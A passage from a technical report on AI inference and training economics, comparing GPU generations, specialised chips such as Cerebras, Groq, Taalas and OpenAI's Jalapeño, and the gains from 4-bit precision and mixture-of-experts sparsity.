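4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8

so each unit of 8-bit arithmetic could do 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth in capacity, 4.2 to 5.1, puts this gain between 1.6 and 2.0. Since the index leaves out software improvements, the gain comes from the changing mix of chips.

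By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only 50% of its peak arithmetic, so they provided 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of peak arithmetic as all other chips combined. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity, and Rubin is a smaller improvement over its predecessor than Blackwell was.

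### Software gains on the same chip

Running new software on an old chip separates software gains from hardware gains. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's throughput on DeepSeek R1 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the H200's didn't change in one of its main set-ups. Software for Hopper, the H200's generation, had been close to the hardware's limit from the start. Nvidia reported that new versions of its inference software made the GB200 up to five times as fast for low-latency work over a similar period.

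The measured ratio between Blackwell and Hopper could thus double in four months without any change in hardware. It would be wrong to expect such gains every year, because they came early in the life of a new chip and the H200 shows that they can stop.

AgentX led to another round of improvements, many of which fixed faults that short requests had never exposed. AMD's inference software had been discarding nine out of ten of the reusable cache sections it found. Fixing this raised the share of input it could reuse from 5.6% to 96%. A scheduling change in SGLang, another inference program, raised throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141%, but the median wait for the first token also rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which throughput figures alone would not show.

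Software can also raise the maximum speed. A program called TileRT compiles all of decoding into one continuous GPU program, so arithmetic, memory reads and communication overlap more. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that one B200 server running TileRT generated up to 500 tokens a second per user with GLM-5, about three times as many as a GB300 rack with ordinary software. At the same cost per token, the B200 server was up to twice as fast.

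MLPerf results combine the gains from all these sources. In the test where requests arrive over time, the best per-chip result for DeepSeek-R1 rose 5.7-fold in the year to September 2026. If the change from the GB300 to Rubin contributed a 2.5-fold gain, then software, lower precision and any other hardware differences together contributed a gain of about 2.3-fold.

### Training gained less

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. For the November 2026 round, which included reinforcement learning, language models and image generation, Koparkar reports up to twice the performance with Rubin. That gain is far smaller than Nvidia's claims for inference and also smaller than the increase in peak throughput. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 3.3 times the GB300's figure.

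No user is waiting for tokens during a training run, so there is no promised speed that the older chip fails to reach. Extra memory bandwidth also helps training less than it helps decode. Rubin's software is new, so later rounds may show a training gain closer to 3.3. A developer who spends mainly on training should still expect each hardware generation to bring a gain closer to twofold than tenfold, and a smaller gain per dollar if the new chips cost more.

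### Extrapolating to later generations

Benchmarks show what a buyer gets today from a particular model at a particular speed, but their ratios don't reliably predict the next generation's gains, because much of the jump from Hopper to Blackwell came from gains that are hard to repeat. Very large models no longer had to be spread over several small servers, and their weights no longer filled most of the memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up less than 4% of a GB200 rack's HBM, so doubling the rack's memory would now only about double the room for caches. Designers also can't repeat the move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic many times.

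Ratios from different operating points also can't be multiplied. Suppose one test finds that Blackwell is 35 times cheaper than Hopper at a speed Hopper can barely reach, and a later test finds that Rubin is 35 times cheaper than Blackwell at a speed Blackwell can barely reach. The product, 1,225, would not be a real thousandfold gain over two generations, because Hopper couldn't serve anyone at the second speed, and at the first speed Rubin's lead over Blackwell would be much smaller.

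Epoch AI's 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to Rubin is a safer guide, because Epoch applies the same workload to every chip. If every later generation improved by the same factor and cost no more per chip, a thousandfold gain would take nearly nine generations, or about nine years if Nvidia kept releasing one a year.

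## Specialised chips: what is gained by giving up flexibility

A chip built for fewer kinds of work can leave out the parts that only the other kinds need, and several companies have tried to beat Nvidia's GPUs this way. Removing programmability alone saves little, since instruction overhead takes only about 11% of the energy in Nvidia's current GPUs. Reducing memory access can save more, and the most specialised designs avoid fetching weights from HBM at every decode step. These designs generate answers many times faster, but there is much less evidence that they make a large model's tokens cheaper.

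### Google's TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño

Google's TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-add circuits. The chip loads one weight into each circuit and streams the input numbers across the grid. Each circuit multiplies the input by its weight, adds the result to a running total, and passes the input and the total on to its neighbours. In a grid of 128 by 128, each input number is read once and used in 128 multiplications.

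The grid wastes capacity on matrices that don't fit it. A matrix 130 columns wide needs two passes through a 128-wide grid, and the second pass uses only two columns. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) notes that large grids can need large batches, or matrix dimensions that are exact multiples of the grid's, to run efficiently.

The TPU is the least specialised chip discussed here and the most successful. Google makes versions for both training and inference. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that in March 2026 none of the three leading models depended exclusively on Nvidia's technology. But the TPU's lead in performance per dollar comes largely from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia's GPUs also have Tensor Cores, which specialise in matrix multiplication, so the two designs differ less than the names "TPU" and "GPU" suggest.

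OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has a similar array but is only for inference. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB300 on Kimi K2.5:

| Measure | Jalapeño | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |
| Top speed for one user (tokens per second) | 694 | 182 | 3.8 |
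| Throughput per kilowatt at 182 tokens per second per user | 6,744 | 120 | 56 |

Jalapeño's advantage over the GB300 is only 1.5-fold for an operator that can batch many users. It rises to 56-fold for an operator that promises every user 182 tokens a second, the GB300's maximum, because at that speed the GB300 loses 99% of its throughput and Jalapeño loses 63%.

The 1.5-fold gain is also per watt of rated chip power, not per dollar. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400, so one Jalapeño produces about 12,700 tokens a second at best and one GB300 about 16,600. Jalapeño gives more tokens per dollar only if it costs less than about three-quarters as much to own as a GB300.

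Rubin is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño because it also uses HBM4. Shan and colleagues found that the two chips produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, although Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, takes a lower margin than Nvidia, which helps keep Jalapeño's cost down.

Jalapeño has about the same peak arithmetic per watt as Rubin does at its 1,800-watt setting, but about twice the memory bandwidth per watt. It also spends less time on fixed delays. OpenAI supplied all the performance figures. Analysts from SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but had seen no AgentX results. OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and production is due to increase during 2027.

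### Cerebras: a whole wafer as one chip

Cerebras makes one chip, the WSE-3, from 84 identical dies that it wires together on the wafer instead of cutting apart. The chip has 900,000 working cores, and half its area is SRAM, which holds the model's weights and the KV cache in place of HBM. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras* that it has 44 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, about 2,600 times that of a B200.

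The wafer's ridge point is 0.74 operations per byte, compared with 1,250 for a GB200 rack. Decoding for a single user takes one operation per byte with 16-bit weights, and more with lower-precision weights, so in theory the wafer can use all its arithmetic capacity without batching.

Cerebras has the best independent evidence of speed. Artificial Analysis measured it running Kimi K2.6 at 981 output tokens a second, 6.7 times the next-fastest GPU-based cloud and 23 times the median, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model nearly 7* (2026). The test did not measure the cost of producing those tokens. At the time, Cerebras was running the model in trials with business customers (Cerebras, 2026).

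Larger models run more slowly on this hardware. Willison (2024) reported in *28th August 2024* that it generated 1,800 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 450 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model needs four wafers, and data leaves each wafer at only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of the rate at which a Blackwell chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer some of the model's layers and passes small intermediate results from one wafer to the next. A single user's token occupies one wafer at a time, so a model spread across twelve wafers needs at least twelve simultaneous requests to keep them all busy.

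Memory capacity is unlikely to grow much soon. It rose only from 40 to 44 gigabytes between the last two generations because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Xie and colleagues expect the next system to use the same wafer at higher power.

Customers who want speed are still buying despite these drawbacks. OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity between 2026 and 2028, and Cerebras went public in May 2026 with $24.6 billion of contracted work, nearly all of it from OpenAI. The first model OpenAI ran on Cerebras chips, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, reaches 2,000 tokens a second, but Xie and colleagues describe it as a distilled model less than a tenth the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex.

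### Groq: fixed schedules and small memories

Groq's processor also keeps its weights in SRAM, but on separate chips with only 500 megabytes each. Its compiler sets in advance when each piece of data will move and which circuit will use it, so the chip doesn't need most of the hardware that a GPU uses to schedule work while it runs.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, in a deal that *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (The Next Platform, 2026) values at $20 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia announced racks of 256 Groq LP30 chips to work beside its Rubin GPUs. The Rubin GPUs handle prefill and attention, which need a lot of memory for caches, while the Groq chips can compute a model's experts.

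DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers. Lockwood calculates that one expert takes 44 megabytes per layer, or 2.5 gigabytes across all layers, five times what an LP30 can hold. He suggests giving each expert its own chip and loading later layers from ordinary DRAM while the chip computes earlier ones. But DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to only eight of the 256 experts, so a single user would leave 97% of the chips idle. Larger batches would use more of the chips, but arithmetic would then become the limit, and Rubin is better at that.

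The pairing therefore makes most sense for customers who will pay for very fast answers. Nvidia based its financial case for the pairing on its own projections of revenue per unit of power. Lockwood points out that these projections leave out the price of the extra racks.

### Taalas: one model built into the silicon

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip as read-only memory. It told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it, but has kept the method secret. The chip also has some SRAM for the KV cache and for adapters, small sets of extra weights that allow limited fine-tuning. It needs no HBM or advanced packaging, but it can't run any other model.

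Taalas's first chip, the HC1, holds Llama 3.1 8B on an 815-square-millimetre die and uses about 200 watts. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for each user, at a twentieth of the build cost and a tenth of the power of existing systems. Taalas ran the tests of both the HC1 and Nvidia's B200. Cerebras runs the same model at roughly 1,900 tokens a second, according to AI Central. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

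The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged, but the second figure is a selling price, and for another very fast service. The cheapest alternative is a GPU shared by many users. Under the earlier cost model, with inputs and outputs of 1,000 tokens and an 8-bit cache, one Blackwell chip could serve about 530 users of Llama 3.1 8B at 35 tokens a second each. At $1.60 an hour, a million output tokens would cost about $0.024. By this rough estimate, Taalas's chip is nearly 500 times as fast for each user but only about three times as cheap per token.

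With a large model, even the threefold saving seems to disappear. The Kaitchup reports 7.6 cents per million tokens and 12,000 tokens a second per user for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The earlier cost model gave 8 cents for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack with short requests. The two figures rest on different assumptions, but they show no sign of a large cost advantage. The Kaitchup calls the DeepSeek-R1 result a simulation, while Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas has already achieved it on 30 chips.

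AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD intends to use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs, but *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that the company has not named a product or a date.

### Keeping a trillion parameters on the chip

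A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, or 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, the only precision the LP30 supports. The costs below follow Xie and colleagues in roughly counting one Cerebras system, or about 50 Groq chips, as $1 million of hardware. For a GB300 rack, the costs use the earlier budget of $4.5 million.

| Chip | Capacity of each | Chips for the weights alone | Hardware cost |
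|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, with HBM | 288 GB | 2 | $0.125 million |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 12 | $12 million |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB | 2,000 | $40 million |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion parameters | 125 | not published |
| Taalas, planned second generation | 20 billion parameters | 50 | not published |

Users' caches also need memory. After storing the weights, twelve wafers would have 28 gigabytes left, enough for three of the coding agents in the earlier cost model, whose caches take 8.3 gigabytes each. Even if each agent received 981 tokens a second, the twelve wafers would produce fewer than 3,000 tokens a second in total. A GB200 rack produces about 15,000 a second for such agents, so the hardware cost per token would be about 14 times as high with Cerebras.

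More wafers would narrow the gap, because they need only one copy of the weights between them. Twenty-four wafers could hold 66 agents. If all of them ran at full speed, the hardware cost per token would be only about a quarter higher than the rack's. That speed is optimistic, because it was measured on a request with about 10,000 input tokens, and these agents have more than 230,000. Xie and colleagues do think Cerebras could become attractive for models of this size, given compressed caches and enough simultaneous users.

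Taalas's method stores the weights compactly but doesn't shrink the caches. A die the size of the HC1, filled entirely with SRAM, could hold 3.3 gigabytes at the density of TSMC's N5 process. One agent's cache would fill two and a half such dies, so holding the caches of 1,550 agents, as a GB200 rack can, would take nearly 4,000. A hard-wired chip for agents would probably still need HBM, or a GPU beside it to handle attention.

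Some customers will pay extra for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was initially 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on that version. A fast chip can therefore be very profitable without making tokens any cheaper.

### How long a model has to last

An operator can load a new model onto a GPU, but a hard-wired chip loses its value when the model built into it becomes outdated. Taalas limits this loss by changing only two of the chip's metal layers for each new model, which takes two months. OpenAI took about 16 months from hiring its first chip designers to finishing the design of its Jalapeño chip. Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering a customised chip in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, the chip order for a model that cost $1 billion to train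 would cost $10 million. A trillion-parameter model would also need about 50 different chips, because each would hold a different part of the model's weights.

Suppose a GPU earns a steady income for five years, and a hard-wired chip earns the same amount per token until its model is retired. If we ignore electricity and the customisation fee, the hard-wired chip breaks even after 60 months divided by its advantage in hardware cost.

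| Hardware cost for the same throughput | Months of use to break even | Months from the model's completion |
|---|---|---|
| a third of the GPU's | 20 | 22 |
| a tenth | 6 | 8 |
| a twentieth | 3 | 5 |

If Taalas's hardware costs a twentieth as much to build, as the company claims, a model has to stay in use for only three months, from two to five months after its completion. The claim is also consistent with the threefold lower cost per token if each card works for about ten months.

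But an old model's tokens lose value as newer models do the same tasks for less. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a chip that starts work two months late can never earn more than

g^(−1/6) / ln(g)

years' worth of its income at the model's release. The price has been falling about five- to tenfold a year, which gives 0.47 to 0.30 years. To match a GPU with five years of steady income, the hard-wired chip would have to cost between a tenth and a seventeenth as much for the same throughput. If GPU rents also fell each year in line with the 49% annual improvement in new chips, a fifth to a seventh would be enough. Taalas's claimed twentieth passes both tests for a small model, though at the harder end there is little margin for idle time or design costs.

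Real models don't follow a smooth curve. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, two months after Cerebras had begun trials of K2.6, so a chip hard-wired with K2.6 and ordered in May would have arrived at about the same time as K3. But speed may keep an older model in use. Many of SemiAnalysis's engineers refused to move from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 because the newer model had no fast version. Hard-wired chips look most promising for stable, high-volume tasks such as transcription or sorting messages, where a better model would add little.

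Flexibility also lengthens the life of a GPU. In his March 2026 keynote, transcribed by NVIDIA (2026), Jensen Huang said that cloud prices for the company's six-year-old Ampere chips were rising, and credited the wide range of software they can run. Nvidia has had trouble with narrower designs. It announced the Rubin CPX, a chip aimed at prefill, in September 2025 but left it out of the March keynote, which Lockwood took to mean that Nvidia had cancelled it.

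### The gain for large models

For large frontier models, these cases suggest that specialised chips cut costs by at most about half compared with GPUs of the same date. Jalapeño roughly matches Rubin in tokens per dollar, and speculative decoding could multiply its throughput by 1.6 to 2 if it works as well as Epoch AI estimates for other systems. Much of the resulting saving would come from software and lower profit margins. Taalas's simulation suggests no clear saving, and Cerebras's tokens probably cost more than a GPU's unless many users share the wafers.

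The far larger ratios come from small models with short inputs. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one chip, which avoids delays from moving data between chips, and its caches are small enough for SRAM. Taalas tested inputs of 1,000 tokens, while Xie and colleagues found a median input of about 96,300 tokens in some 432,000 requests from coding agents. Users of frontier-level AI could still get a twentyfold saving if a model small enough to hard-wire became that capable, but this would be due mostly to the improvement in the model.

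## Experiments on low precision and sparsity

A chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers quickly or skips half the weights saves money only if models still work well under those conditions. Developers have trained large models mostly in 4 bits with a small loss of quality. Using fewer than 4 bits seems to reduce memory use by a further factor of about 1.5, with little or no gain in arithmetic. Sending each token through a small part of the model saves much more arithmetic, but the rest of the model still takes up memory. These methods change the model, so the results mostly concern the cost of reaching a given level of capability.

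### How a 4-bit format works

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and the industry standard MXFP4. Both can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To store a matrix, the chip splits it into blocks, divides each block by a scale factor and rounds the results to the nearest of these numbers (quantization). Multiplying by the scale factor later roughly recovers the original values.

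NVFP4 has one scale factor for every 16 numbers, and MXFP4 has one for every 32. MXFP4's scale factors must be powers of two, while NVFP4's can also fall between them. Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.4. The ideal scale factor is 3.4 / 6, or about 0.57, which turns that value into 6. NVFP4 can come close with 0.5625, while MXFP4 has to round up to 1.

| Original value | Stored in NVFP4 | Recovered from NVFP4 | Stored in and recovered from MXFP4 |
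|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 6 | 3.375 | 3 |
| 2.3 | 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

These invented values happen to suit NVFP4, but they illustrate a real weakness of MXFP4. With a scale factor of 1, no number in this block can round to 4 or 6, so part of an already small range goes unused. MXFP4 does take slightly less memory, though, at 4.25 bits per number instead of NVFP4's 4.5.

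### Training mostly in 4 bits

Training is harder to do in 4 bits than inference. For each weight matrix, the chip does one multiplication to make predictions and two to calculate gradients, which indicate how to change the weights. Many gradients are tiny. If the smallest step is 0.5, ordinary rounding always turns a gradient of 0.1 into zero, so the weight never changes. Nvidia's method rounds gradients at random, so that 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, and the average is still 0.1. It also mixes the numbers within small groups before rounding, which spreads out any extreme value, and the mixing cancels out in the multiplication. The main copy of the weights stays in 32 bits, so the savings are in arithmetic and data movement, not in storing that copy.

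Nvidia tested the method by training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in NVFP4 and once mostly in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. In coding, the scores were 56.7% for the 4-bit model and 59.5% for the 8-bit model.

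Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in 16 bits rather than 4. These blocks contain 16% of the layers that multiply by weight matrices. Attention, the output layer and the table that turns tokens into numbers also stayed at higher precision. When every weight layer was in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

Several groups have since run similar comparisons. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of earlier methods and tested them on two models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the largest run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, tried AMD's version on an open model from OpenAI.

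| Model | Training tokens | Format | Extra loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% | 8-bit run |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% | 16-bit run |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% | 16-bit run |
| 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% | short 16-bit branches |
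| 20 billion, mixture of experts | 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% | 16-bit run |

The two smallest gaps are also the least certain. Nvidia took copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, instead of training a second model in 16 bits from the start. The copies had learned almost everything in 4 bits, so a model trained entirely in 16 bits might have outperformed the 4-bit model by more.

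AMD's run lasted only about 2 billion tokens, on chips that simulated 4-bit rounding without running any faster. Agrusa and colleagues found that such short runs can mislead, because weaker methods often looked better at first and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model also diverged when every layer was in 4 bits, but only after 300 billion tokens.

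### How much faster training gets

A GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and a GB300 three times as fast. The layers kept at higher precision reduce that gain. The table is based on the assumptions that these layers account for 16% of the arithmetic and that only arithmetic takes time.

| Precision of the other 16% | GB200, gain over 8-bit training | GB300, gain over 8-bit training |
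|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.35 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 bits | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |

Removing the extra loss requires longer training, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives a rough idea of how much longer. On an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 had a loss gap of 2.5% and NVFP4 a gap of 1.5%, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing each further percentage point also took 36% more tokens, closing a gap of 1.5% would take about 60% more. That would cancel nearly all the gain on a GB200 and leave a gain of at most 1.4 times on a GB300. Closing a gap of 0.4% would take only about 13% more tokens.

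Raising the precision late in training narrows the gap with less extra computation. When Nvidia switched the forward multiplications to 16 bits for the last 18% of the 12-billion-parameter run, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%, and only about 6% of the run's arithmetic used the higher precision. A realistic gain from training in 4 bits instead of 8 is therefore about 1.5 to 2 times.

### Where fewer bits stop paying

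Developers want to know the best precision before they pay for a large run. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits to find a general rule. They concluded that lower precision acts like a smaller model:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube is there because three things lose precision: the weights, the intermediate results and the KV cache. Each extra bit adds less than the one before. If cost grows in proportion to the number of bits, the best choice is 7 or 8 bits at any budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision.

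Better rounding methods soon lowered that optimum. *QuEST* (2025) found 4 bits slightly better than 3 and better than any higher precision. Its method could train models stably even with 1-bit weights and intermediate results, but 1 bit wasn't the most efficient choice.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) then moved the optimum back up for large budgets. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, they added a term for errors that neither a larger model nor more data removes. They illustrate it with a single weight that should ideally be 0.25 but has to be rounded to a whole number by the chip. The best available value is 0, which gives a loss of 0.0625. But training keeps pushing the weight back and forth, so it rounds to 1 in a quarter of the steps, and the average loss is three times as high, however long training lasts.

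As the training budget grows, the loss caused by low precision remains while other sources of loss shrink, so higher precision eventually becomes the better choice. Kim and colleagues assumed that 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 4-bit arithmetic 3 times as fast. On those assumptions, the forward multiplications should move from 4 bits to 8 bits at about 10^20 operations, and everything else should follow by about 5 × 10^22, which is far fewer operations than frontier models use in training.

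There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold is this low. The largest model in the experiments had 0.9 billion parameters and trained with about 2 × 10^20 operations, so the second threshold is extrapolated to 250 times that compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra used roughly 6.6 × 10^24 operations, more than 100 times the threshold, yet its measured gap was smaller than those of Nvidia's smaller models. Chips with a faster 4-bit mode would also raise the threshold.

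The back-and-forth error can also be reduced. Wang and colleagues detected weights that kept flipping and moved them to the centre of their current rounding interval. This cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, concludes that low precision need not limit how far error can fall, but that error then falls more slowly as computing grows.

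Training can use different precisions for different multiplications. In a 430-million-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that 4-bit forward multiplications raised loss by 0.94–1.22%, while 4-bit backward multiplications raised it by 0.32–0.72%. The backward multiplications make up two-thirds of the arithmetic. At the speeds they assumed, doing only the backward multiplications in 4 bits and the rest in 8 bits would be about 1.36 times as fast as 8-bit training.

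### The gain left below 4 bits

Using numbers with very few bits helps inference more, because decode spends so much time reading weights. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how best to use a fixed amount of memory. They trained three models on 150 billion tokens each, with each model's weights taking up about 7.8 gigabytes.

| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
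|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 improved results substantially. Going from 4 bits to 1 improved them less on most tests and worsened them in mathematics. Training the 1-bit model also took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as training the 4-bit one.

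Maskey and colleagues' fitted curve gives an estimate of the remaining memory saving. Their formats take 4.25 and 1.25 bits per weight, including scale factors. According to the curve, a 4.25-bit weight is equivalent to 0.72 of a full-precision weight, and a 1.25-bit weight to 0.31. A model with 1.25-bit weights therefore needs 2.3 times as many weights to match one with 4.25-bit weights, but each weight is 3.4 times smaller, so total memory falls by a factor of about 1.5. It would fall by a factor of 3.4 only if the shorter weights did not reduce quality.

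Even the 1.5-fold gain doesn't make a busy server faster. The test programs expanded the short weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so they saved reading time but no arithmetic. Once the batch size reached 256, short weights gave no speedup over 16-bit ones. Kimi K2.6's weights already fill so little of a GB200 rack's memory that shrinking them further would free little space for users. The gain matters more for chips that hold the whole model in SRAM, because a model two-thirds the size needs about two-thirds as many chips.

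Developers can also reduce the number of bits in each of a model's weights after training, which is cheaper but usually reduces quality more. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) did this to the experts in two Mixtral models, with 47 and 141 billion parameters. Scores on eight tests barely fell at 3 bits but fell significantly at 2. Kumar and colleagues found that quality suffers more when a model was trained on more data, perhaps because a model that has learned more stores more information in each weight. Developers tend to train widely used models on a lot of data, so those models may be the hardest to compress afterwards.

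### Three kinds of sparsity

Sparsity can save arithmetic, memory traffic or memory capacity, and few methods save all three.

| What the model skips | Arithmetic | Memory traffic | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of every four weights | halves in those layers | falls by about a quarter at 4 bits | falls by about a quarter at 4 bits |
| Most experts | falls to the active share | falls only with few users | no saving |
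| Most earlier tokens, in attention | falls for long inputs | falls for long inputs | no saving unless the cache is also compressed |

The first row shows the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia's chips support. Four 4-bit weights take 16 bits. Storing only two of them takes 12 bits: 8 for the weights and 2 for each weight's position. Decode speed depends on reading the weights, so decode could become at most 1.33 times as fast.

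Removing weights also makes the model worse. If the pruned model is only as good as an unpruned one with 70% of the original parameters, halving the arithmetic yields a 1.4-fold gain. If it is only as good as one with half the parameters, there is no gain over training the smaller model.

Removing whole parts of a network produces a smaller model that runs on any chip and needs less arithmetic, memory traffic and memory capacity. Dally's slides include an 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made this way and then trained to imitate a larger one. It scored 69.5 on a test of general knowledge after training on 0.4 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 scored 65 after training on 15 trillion. The comparison excludes the cost of training the larger model, which a developer has to pay at least once.

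### How sparse the experts should be

Mixture-of-experts models skip far more than half their weights for each token. In Qwen3-MoE-30B, an open model, the experts hold about 90% of the parameters, and each token uses 8 of 128 experts. About 84% of the parameters are therefore inactive for any one token, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026).

Researchers test whether this makes training more efficient by fixing the amount of arithmetic and varying the share of the model that each token uses. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) did so for five amounts of arithmetic, starting from a formula that Abnar and colleagues had studied in 2025. In every case, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model also had more parameters in total, so it took more memory to hold, but fewer active ones, so it needed less arithmetic per token.

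*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) found that loss hardly changes around the best ratio of total to active parameters. A developer can therefore choose a smaller total and save memory while barely reducing quality. This may be one reason why large models use such different shares of their parameters for each token, such as 10% in Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3% in Kimi K2.6.

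Attention also limits the saving, because making the experts sparser doesn't reduce the arithmetic that attention needs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* that the best division of arithmetic between experts and attention changes with both the budget and the sparsity. A developer who only adds experts to an old design will miss part of the gain.

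### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at a time

A model the size of Kimi K2.6 shows how much of the saving reaches the operator. It does about 3% of the 2 trillion operations per token that a dense model of the same size needs, but takes up just as much memory. (A dense model uses every parameter for every token.)

The table gives the time for one decode step on a GB200 rack running at its peak speeds, without caches or delays. It assumes each token is routed to experts at random, so B users together need a share 1 − 0.968^B of the weights.

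| Users at once | Share of weights the sparse model reads | Sparse model (ms) | Dense model (ms) | Gain from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.87 | 31 times |
| 10 | 28% | 0.24 | 0.87 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 96% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.04 times |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.87 | 2.8 | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.89 | 28 | 31 times |

Sparsity gives its full gain only with very few or very many users. A single user activates few experts, so the rack reads few weights. With 10,000 users, the dense model runs out of arithmetic capacity, so the sparse model benefits from needing less arithmetic. At 100 users, the sparse model reads almost all its weights, and doing less arithmetic doesn't help because the arithmetic units would be idle while data loads anyway. The dense model would also be more capable, so the gain at equal quality is smaller than the gain shown in the table.

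At 1,000 users, the sparse model would run almost ten times as fast with ten times the memory bandwidth, but no faster with ten times the arithmetic speed or with its active parameters halved to 16 billion. The dense model would run about three times as fast with ten times the arithmetic speed, but no faster with the extra bandwidth. Sparser models therefore need faster memory for their reduced arithmetic to make tokens cheaper.

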